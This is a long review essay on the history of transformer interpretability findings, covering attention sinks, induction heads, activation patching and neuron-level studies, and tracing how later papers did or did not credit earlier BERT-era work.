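That test came about by accident. In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, was trying to get language models to handle conversations longer than their training texts. Xiao describes this in *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 post on MIT HAN Lab's blog.

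When a decoder generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token. The obvious way to limit it is window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that window attention failed as soon as the first few tokens left the cache, even when those tokens were thousands of words back and had nothing to do with the current sentence.

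They measured the failure with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each row compares caches of the same total size:

| Model | Recent tokens only | With the first token | With the first four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
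| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

The damage varies widely. Llama-2 and MPT stop working, while the perplexity of Falcon and Pythia less than doubles. All four recover when the cache includes the first tokens again.

Line breaks worked nearly as well as the original opening tokens, so position mattered much more than the words. On a book of 65,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a perplexity of 5,158 with recent tokens only, 5.40 with the four original opening tokens restored, and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place. Xiao borrowed the name "attention sink" from graph theory, where a sink is a point with connections coming in but none going out.

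Xiao and colleagues' fix, StreamingLLM, needs no retraining and keeps the first four tokens permanently, along with a moving window of recent ones. Models stayed stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22 times faster than with the only other method that worked, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. StreamingLLM doesn't give a model a longer memory, though, and they report that accuracy drops to zero once the answer to a question has left the cache.

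### Why removing a no-op does so much damage

The softmax formula, which turns scores (logits) into attention weights, reconciles the gradient result with the caching failure, even though the same kind of token seems unimportant in the first and indispensable in the second.

Take a head that sees ten tokens. The sink has a logit of 5 and the other nine have logits of 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are

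$$\alpha_{\text{sink}} = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 9} \approx 0.943 \qquad \alpha_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{157.4} \approx 0.0064$$

The sink takes 94 per cent of the attention, and the other nine tokens share the rest. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Raising the sink's logit slightly has little effect, as the small gradients in BERT indicate.

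Dropping the sink from the cache leaves nine weights that must still add up to one, so each rises to 1/9, or about 0.111, which is 17 times its previous value. A head that had added almost nothing to the hidden state now adds the full average of those nine tokens' value vectors. If this happens in most heads of most layers at once, later layers receive hidden states unlike any they received in training.

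The example assumes that the sink's value vector is small. Kobayashi and colleagues had shown the same for BERT's separator token three years earlier, and their result would have helped explain the caching failure.

### The citation record

Xiao and colleagues do not cite Clark and colleagues, Vig and Belinkov, or Kobayashi and colleagues in the version published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, or in its supplement. The Clark in the reference list is Peter Clark, cited for a set of school science questions.

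The supplement's evidence for a sink in BERT consists of attention maps for one sentence. The maps come from the uncased version of the model, which ignores capital letters. Clark and colleagues had mentioned in 2019 that this version shows a similar pattern.

However, they had encountered the no-op idea in the quantization research they cite, which includes a 2023 paper by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort subtitled "Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing".

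Xiao's 2025 post partly corrects the record. Under the heading "Not a New Phenomenon", it describes the BERT result, quotes the no-op explanation and cites the 2019 paper, but it doesn't mention the GPT-2 result. Xiao doesn't say when the team learned of the BERT paper, so it's unclear from the post whether any of them knew of it in 2023. But Xiao describes noticing the pattern while plotting Llama-2's attention, which supports the guess that they hadn't read the paper.

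The omission then spread to later papers. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, include a section on earlier observations of sinks that credits no work from before 2023. They note that sinks also occur in encoder models such as BERT, and cite the paper that introduced BERT. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, do list both 2019 papers. In their acknowledgements, they thank Yonatan Belinkov, co-author of the GPT-2 study, for suggesting additional references. They don't say which ones, but the 2019 papers were probably among them. Even so, when they describe sinks as an "approximate no-op", they credit Gu and colleagues with the point.

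| Later work | BERT's separator (2019) | GPT-2's first token (2019) | Short vectors in BERT (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Gu and colleagues | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Barbero and colleagues | cited | cited | omitted |
| MIT HAN Lab | discussed | omitted | omitted |

### What causes a sink

The later papers explain much more about what causes attention sinks than the earlier ones do, because the later researchers trained models from scratch and changed one thing at a time.

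Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. By this measure, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink, as do 77 per cent in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2. The text doesn't have to be meaningful, since 91 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads still have a sink on random tokens. But none do when the input is a single repeated token. Llama adds no position information to its input vectors, so identical tokens all get the same hidden state, including the first. GPT-2 does add position information, and it still has sinks when the input is a repeated token.

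They then trained small models of about 60 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary) with different kinds of attention:

| Type of attention | Heads with a sink at the first token (%) | Prediction error (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, with weights that add up to one | 30.24 | 3.74 |
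| Sigmoid, without that requirement | 0.44 | 3.70 |

In the second row, the sinks have moved to the extra key, where 73 per cent of heads now have one. The last two rows use the same function to score tokens and differ only in whether the weights must add up to one. Without that requirement, the sinks almost disappear and the model predicts text no worse. In models with a billion parameters, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 per cent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

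Xiao and colleagues had only argued that the softmax causes attention sinks. Gu and colleagues removed the softmax and the sinks disappeared, which is much better evidence than anyone had in 2019.

The experiments also bear on whether sinks in BERT and Llama share a mechanism. BERT rescales its hidden states after each part of a layer, while Llama does so before. Gu and colleagues trained a decoder with BERT's arrangement and still found sinks, in 13.5 per cent of heads. They didn't train an encoder, so they didn't test the effect of the causal mask, which Llama has and BERT lacks.

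Barbero and colleagues asked what a model gains from having sinks. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the hidden states may become too similar to tell apart, a problem they call over-mixing. Tokens influence one another along paths through the layers, and they derive a bound on this influence in which the attention weights along each path multiply. In the ten-token example, a two-layer path between ordinary tokens carries 0.111 × 0.111, or about 1.2 per cent, without a sink and about 0.004 per cent with one.

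To check this, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. They also predicted that longer training texts and larger models would produce more sinks. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost none, while those trained on longer texts formed many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink (over 80 per cent of the attention) rose from 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model.

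The result on text length is convincing because nothing else differed between those models. The result on size is less convincing because it rests on three models, and Pythia was the only one of the five families Gu and colleagues compared in which larger models tended to have more obvious sinks.

BERT also fits this theory poorly. It has only 12 layers, and its separator is a strong sink on passages of at most 128 tokens, a length at which the small decoders formed almost no sinks. One possible reason is that BERT's input always contains a separator. Barbero and colleagues found that always starting the text with the same token raised the share of heads with a sink from 65 to 91 per cent. Another possible reason is that encoders mix faster, because every token can attend to every other. Nobody seems to have tested over-mixing in BERT directly.

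Old and new accounts of how single heads behave agree closely. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest. The BERT head that attends to verbs, and otherwise to the separator, works the same way.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A second finding about BERT has a similar history. *BERT Busters* (2021), by Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, showed that BERT depends on a few outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the hidden state where the rescaling step has unusually large parameters. The same coordinates stand out throughout the model. Switching them off changed less than 0.0001 per cent of the model's weights but badly damaged its predictions. Several other encoders and GPT-2 behaved the same way.

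Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few activations in decoders such as Llama-2 can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. They occur in fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token, and hardly change with the text. Setting four of them to zero made Llama-2-7B useless, but replacing them with their average values made almost no difference, so the model apparently needs them as constants.

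With both outlier dimensions and massive activations, a model depends on a few extreme values in fixed places. But an outlier dimension affects every token, whereas a massive activation occurs at only a few tokens. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction when they review work on outliers, and mention a 2024 study that found the two kinds need different remedies. The work on massive activations is therefore an extension of the 2021 paper. Sun and colleagues cite and discuss that paper in their related work, but Gu and colleagues leave it out.

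Massive activations also help explain how attention sinks form in decoders. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state has a far larger norm than the others from about the second layer. Rescaling then shrinks all but the few extreme coordinates, which remain dominant. As a result, the first token's key points in an unusual direction close to the other tokens' queries, so it gets high attention scores even though its norm is small.

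The sink token's value vector is also short. Gu and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and 2024 for this, but Kobayashi and colleagues had already found the same for BERT's separator token in 2020.

A model can have attention sinks without massive activations. When Gu and colleagues gave their models an extra key to serve as the sink, the massive activations disappeared. Massive activations seem to develop when a model has no built-in sink for spare attention.

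### Changes to the architecture

Designers have since begun to give models a dedicated place for unneeded attention. Xiao and colleagues trained a model of 160 million parameters with a special sink token at the start of every text. The model needed to keep only that one initial token in its cache to reach a perplexity of 18.01, while an ordinary model needed several of its first tokens to do as well. But the model came to depend on the sink token. Without it, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its first tokens.

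OpenAI built a simpler version into gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Each head has one learned number $b$ in the denominator of its softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the logit. With $b = 5$ and nine tokens at 0, the tokens receive less than 6 per cent of the attention between them, exactly as in the earlier example, but no token has to act as the sink. By MIT HAN Lab's account, OpenAI's documentation credits StreamingLLM for the idea. Evan Miller had proposed a version with $b$ fixed at 0 in 2023. When Xiao and colleagues tried that version, the model still used some of its first tokens as sinks, so letting each head learn the number may matter.

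Before any of these designs appeared, Kobayashi and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by suggesting that someone design an attention mechanism that can collect almost nothing from its input, since BERT was already using the separator token to do this. There is no sign that the later designers had read the paper.

Gated attention solves the problem by multiplying the head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The weights still add up to one, but the head can contribute almost nothing, whatever its weights are. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the result in its subtitle as "attention-sink-free". Gu and colleagues note that Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed gated attention in 2023 to reduce outliers.

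Research on the cause continues. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks to a circuit in GPT-2, the model in which Vig and Belinkov had filtered them out. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a model must respond only when a trigger appears, much as the apostrophe head does. The claim is limited to softmax attention, so it is compatible with the sigmoid models that Gu and colleagues trained, which worked without sinks because their attention weights did not have to add up to one.

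## What was new about induction heads and circuits?

The new part was the explanation of how two attention heads in different layers work together. By 2020, NLP researchers had identified many heads with recognisable functions and shown that models still worked without most of the others. Some researchers were also swapping activations between inputs, but the field mostly described what each head did by itself. The 2022 report on induction heads cites part of this work, so it extended earlier findings rather than rediscovering them.

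### Specialised heads before 2021

Some of BERT's heads follow position. Four of them give more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five give more than half to the next one. Others follow grammar. To measure this, Clark and colleagues took the word that received most of a head's attention as that head's prediction. They compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance:

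| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Modifying noun to noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |

The gap between a head's accuracy and the rule's matters more than the head's accuracy alone. The head for modifying nouns is right 70 per cent of the time, but so is the rule, so this score is no evidence that the head follows grammar.

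*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* sorted attention maps into five patterns that recur across heads: attention to special tokens, attention to neighbouring tokens, a mixture of the two, attention within one sentence of a pair, and everything else. The researchers labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. They thought only the irregular "everything else" maps were likely to reflect grammar or meaning, and these made up 32 to 61 per cent of the maps, depending on the task. They found that switching off certain heads could improve BERT's performance by up to 3.2 percentage points.

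The most detailed study of which heads matter came from machine translation. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined models that translate English into Russian, German or French. These combine an encoder, which reads the English sentence, with a decoder, which writes the translation. Among the encoder's 48 heads they identified three functions:

- positional heads, whose strongest attention goes to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time
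- syntactic heads, which find a grammatical relation at least 10 per cent more accurately than a fixed-distance rule
- a rare-word head in the first layer, which attends to the least frequent words in the sentence

In a model trained on film subtitles, the rare-word head picked the rarest token in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

To find out whether the remaining heads did anything useful, they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

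$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Each gate ended up almost fully open or closed, so the researchers could remove the heads whose gates had closed. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 with four heads left.

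Pruning removed the heads with identifiable functions last. With 17 heads left, every function was still present. When the researchers removed more, some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so a head's function isn't entirely fixed.

They also pruned the decoder's heads and those that connect it to the encoder, 144 in all, and then trained models from scratch with the same reduced sets of heads:

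| Heads left | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The models trained from scratch did worse at every size, so spare heads seem to help a model learn, even if it doesn't need them afterwards.

It's less clear that function explains which heads matter in BERT. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found almost no correlation between whether a head survived repeated pruning and whether its attention pattern was irregular (0.015, or 0.025 after a correction for vector length). Many of the important heads attended to neighbouring tokens, which looked redundant to the researchers. The work on induction heads gave one reason a model might need such heads.

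### How two heads complete a pattern

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the model should predict "Curie" next. In general, the pattern is A B … A, and the prediction is B.

A single attention head can't easily do this. At the second "Marie", it needs to attend to "Curie" because the word before "Curie" was "Marie". But the attention score depends only on the hidden states of the two tokens it compares, and before any attention, the hidden state for "Curie" contains no information about "Marie".

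Two heads in different layers can solve the problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Curie" attends to "Marie" and adds a mark to the hidden state of "Curie", which amounts to "the token before this one was Marie".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marie" produces a query that matches this mark, so it attends to "Curie".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Curie" into the current hidden state, which makes "Curie" a more likely next token.

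In a simplified version with one previous-token head, let $x_j$ be the input vector of token $j$, and let $P$ be the matrix that the head applies when it copies from the token before. The hidden state becomes

$$h_j = x_j + P x_{j-1}$$

The induction head's attention score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ then includes the term

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\, x_{j-1}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce its queries and keys. Training makes this term large when $x_{j-1}$ and $x_i$ are the same token. The earlier head's output has become part of the later head's key, which the researchers call K-composition.

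Anthropic researchers first described this circuit in December 2021, in models with two layers and no MLPs. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) gave a definition that also works for models whose weights are too complicated to read. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the repeat by knowing which words usually go together.

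None of the earlier studies explained how induction heads depend on previous-token heads. An attention map of a previous-token head shows only that it attends one position back, not that another head depends on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who otherwise criticize how newcomers treated older work, agree that the induction-head research went beyond describing individual heads by explaining how pairs of them interact.

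Heads that meet the definition may use different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. This requires position information in the hidden states, which the models in their main experiments didn't have.

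Two outside researchers checked the findings, and their comments appear with the report. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of a previous-token head with attention to exactly the previous token. This recovered 99 per cent of the accuracy lost by removing the head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65 per cent, and adding matches of two tokens recovered another 10. The simple description therefore accounts for nearly everything the previous-token head does, but misses about a quarter of what the induction head does. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

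### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads provide most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text and at the 50th. By this measure, it appeared abruptly during training. Early in training, the error was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. After a short window, it was about 0.4 nats lower. Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models showed neither induction heads nor the abrupt change in in-context learning.

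The models' mistakes changed as expected. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at predicting the later parts of "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause, so the researchers altered the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with that of the token before it:

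$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The previous-token head is then no longer necessary, and one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement, and it came earlier in two-layer models.

They also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. But they did not run this experiment on their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Their own assessment of the evidence reflects the difference:

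| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came partly from examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also attended to the matching word when a sentence was repeated in French or German. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention in the right places on an invented classification task where, for example, a month paired with an animal was always labelled 0. These heads show that induction can be more flexible than literal copying, but a few examples can't establish how much of in-context learning depends on it.

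The measure is also rather crude. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model scores about the same as one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model is far better at using examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues found this strange, and they named the main alternative explanation, that other combinations of heads form at the same time as induction heads and account for more of the in-context learning in larger models.

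Later research has given that alternative some support. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed heads from 12 language models and tested how well the models could learn a task from a few examples. Performance depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many of the function vector heads had started as induction heads. The result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 report, because learning from examples is a narrower ability than the one Olsson and colleagues measured. But it makes their hypothesis about large models less likely, at least for the ability most people mean by in-context learning.

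### Activation patching before ROME

Researchers need interventions to find circuits like these in larger models. The most common one is activation patching, which means swapping activations between inputs. Neel Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper in his guide.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to find the source of gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. They took the ratio as their measure of bias:

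$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. This change in the output is the total effect of changing the word. To find out how much of it passes through one component, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the component to the value it takes for "man". The indirect effect is

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}}}{y} - 1$$

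For example, if patching one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1. They also did the reverse, changing the word while holding the component at its old value, to measure the effect that doesn't pass through the component.

To study attention heads, they used longer sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, cancelling part of what the ten contributed.

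To test whether heads interact, Vig and colleagues added up the effects of patching each head separately and compared the sum with the effect of patching all heads at once. The two differed by at most 11.3 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the heads worked mainly independently. The comparison tested whether the effects add up, but it did not trace the output of one head into the key of another, which the induction-head work did a year later.

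They repeated some of the experiments on BERT and two other encoders, where the main patterns also appeared, but less strongly.

Researchers were already intervening on language models in 2018, when Mario Giulianelli and colleagues changed the hidden states of a recurrent model and observed the effect on its verb predictions. Vig and colleagues added the separation of direct from indirect effects.

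Atticus Geiger and colleagues independently used a similar swap in 2020, which they called an interchange intervention. They had trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, including sentences with "not". To test whether BERT computed the relation between two words (such as "dog" and "animal") as a separate step, they swapped activations between examples and checked whether its answer changed as it would if BERT worked that way.

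In the 2022 ROME paper, Kevin Meng and colleagues investigated where GPT-2 stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones recovered it. They cited Vig and colleagues and described their own method as a form of causal mediation analysis. Nanda's guide, where many newcomers probably learned about the technique, did not properly credit Vig and colleagues.

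Crediting ROME with activation patching gets both the dates and the method wrong. In the usual form of activation patching, the replacement activations come from a different meaningful input. Vig's and Geiger's groups had both done this before ROME, which instead took its replacements from the same sentence before noise was added.

### From single patches to whole circuits

Kevin Wang and colleagues combined patching with the study of how heads compose to learn how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They patched individual routes between components to see which heads passed information to which others, and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and the last group copies the other name. Previous-token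 heads and induction heads both help to detect the repetition.

This is a much fuller explanation than a list of important heads, but it covers only one narrow type of sentence. Because the circuit is so complicated, researchers also needed a way to check whether the explanation was right. Two different communities each proposed one.

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues brought to neural networks from the theory of causality, compares a network with a simpler procedure. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first adds the first two and stores the sum in a particular activation. The stored sum should be 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. If we run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace that activation with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right.

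Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in December 2022, checks whether the network's output stays the same. For the same hypothesis, it would replace the activation with one from an input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as 0, 3, 8. It would also replace every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from a random input. The hypothesis passes if the network still outputs 6.

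Each test can catch an error that the other might miss. A single interchange shows that an activation carries the sum, but it leaves the other activations alone, so it doesn't test the claim that they are irrelevant. Scrubbing tests that claim but doesn't check whether a different sum would lead to the right new answer.

Causal scrubbing overlaps with the work on causal abstraction, since both methods judge an explanation by replacing activations that it treats as interchangeable or meaningful. Some alignment researchers have suspected that causal scrubbing duplicated that work, but the tests differ enough that "reinvention" seems too strong. Geiger and colleagues later described both methods, along with activation patching, in a single theory of causal abstraction.

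### The citation record

For heads and patching, the later papers generally acknowledge the earlier ones:

| Later work | Earlier work | Citation record |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* | Voita and colleagues | discussed |
| Vig and colleagues | Clark and colleagues | discussed |
| Vig and colleagues | *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* | cited in passing |
| Olsson and colleagues | Clark and colleagues, Voita and colleagues | cited in passing |
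| ROME paper | Vig and colleagues | cited |
| Nanda's 2022 guide | Vig and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues | credits ROME instead |

Olsson and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that previous-token heads form in many transformers, and refer readers to their group's 2021 report for a longer discussion of earlier work. That report credited Kobayashi and colleagues for the method it used to weight attention by vector length, and noted that an induction head attends to the first token when it has nothing to copy. At least some mechanistic interpretability researchers therefore knew part of the BERT literature two years before the paper on attention sinks.

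By 2025, mechanistic interpretability could also be credited with work that predated the term. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) credits "mechanistic interpretability" with discovering that attention heads specialise in linguistic relations. The papers it cites for this, by Clark and colleagues and by Vig and Belinkov, came out in 2019, before the term had appeared in public.

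## Were neuron and sparse-feature findings new?

Many of the neuron and sparse-feature findings were not new. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers found single neurons that track sentiment, grammatical number, tense and facts, and changed a model's output by changing those neurons. Sparse codes for word vectors go back to at least 2015. The later work on decoder models added an explanation of why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and evidence for it in real language models. This work mostly cites its predecessors, although one group acknowledged that a 2017 finding already implied a result they had presented as novel.

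### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict text would learn features useful for other tasks. They were not looking for individual neurons. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon reviews for about a month. The network read one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicted the next.

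They then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the neurons' values at the end of each one, and trained logistic regression classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative. The classifiers had an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. One neuron stood out among those the classifiers relied on. On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

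| Classifier on IMDB reviews | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The sentiment neuron and a threshold | 92.30 |
| All 4,096 neurons | 92.88 |
| A strong supervised classifier based on short word sequences | 91.87 |
| The best published result at the time | 94.09 |

They concluded from the small gap between the first two rows that the neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. The accuracy figures can't quite show this, because other neurons might carry the same information. Testing it would require removing the neuron and retraining the classifier on the other 4,095.

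The researchers also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text. The model wrote enthusiastic reviews of trousers and hammocks when the value was 1, and complaints when it was −1, although some of the complaints still contained a positive sentence. So the first well-known neuron study of a language model already included both a correlation and an intervention, unlike much of the early work on BERT's attention heads.

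### Neurons for grammar

The most thorough of the early studies is by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They asked how a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia chooses between "greets" and "greet" when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. They switched off each of its 1,300 neurons in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the right verb form. Only two neurons had a large effect:

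| Sentence | Intact network (%) | Without neuron 988 (%) | Without neuron 776 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | little change | little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 54.2 | little change |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | little change | 48.0 |

Neuron 988 encodes singular subjects and neuron 776 plural ones. Without the relevant neuron, the network performs at about chance level on the harder sentences.

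They could also explain how the two neurons work. In this type of network, each neuron has a memory $C_t$ that changes at every word:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. At "boy", the singular neuron's input gate opens and its memory stores a singular subject. The input gate then stays nearly shut until the verb, so "cars" cannot overwrite that memory. Another neuron, which tracks the structure of the sentence, has strong connections to the two number neurons. In easy sentences the network does not need the two number neurons, because a larger group of neurons stores the number of the most recent noun.

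This is a small circuit, although Lakretz and colleagues didn't call it one. They wrote that the field lacked a "mechanistic understanding" of how such networks handle agreement, a year before the term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in public.

Testing neurons one by one is slow and requires a behaviour to test. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, instead ranked all the neurons by their importance to a linguistic property. They trained a linear probe with the loss

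$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the label of word $x_i$ and $\theta$ contains the probe's weights. The $\lambda_1$ term favours a few neurons, while the $\lambda_2$ term keeps groups of correlated neurons together. The neurons with the largest weights come first in the ranking.

They tested the ranking on a translation model. A probe for English parts of speech scored 93.5 per cent with all the neurons, 69.8 per cent with only the top tenth, and 15.8 per cent with only the bottom tenth. But when they retrained the probe on each subset, it scored 89.1 per cent with the top tenth and 80.6 per cent with the bottom tenth, so even the lowest-ranked neurons held most of the information. How concentrated the information was depended on the property, ranging from a couple of neurons for the names of the months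 to several dozen for nouns and verbs.

In a companion paper, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues looked for important neurons without using labels. They trained 18 models and ranked each neuron by how closely it matched a neuron in another model. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

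They then used neurons to control the translation. Changing the value of one neuron turned a past-tense verb into the present tense in 67 per cent of cases, and the reverse worked in 49 per cent. Changing singular to plural or back worked in at most 37 per cent of cases and changing gender in 21 per cent, even with five neurons. They suspected the model spreads these properties over more neurons.

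### Neurons in BERT

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the ranking method to BERT and three other models. In BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons (hidden-state coordinates) were enough to label parts of speech with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.0 per cent for all of them. A harder grammatical task needed 1,500. In control tasks, selectivity was 32 points with the 400 selected neurons and 14 with the full set, so the smaller probe relied less on memorizing words.

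Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT sentences with the answer blanked out and examined the 36,864 neurons in the middle of its MLPs. For each neuron, they raised the value from zero to its actual level $\bar{w}$ in 20 small steps and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

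$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

A neuron might score highly only because of how one sentence was worded, so the researchers wrote each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most versions. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost none.

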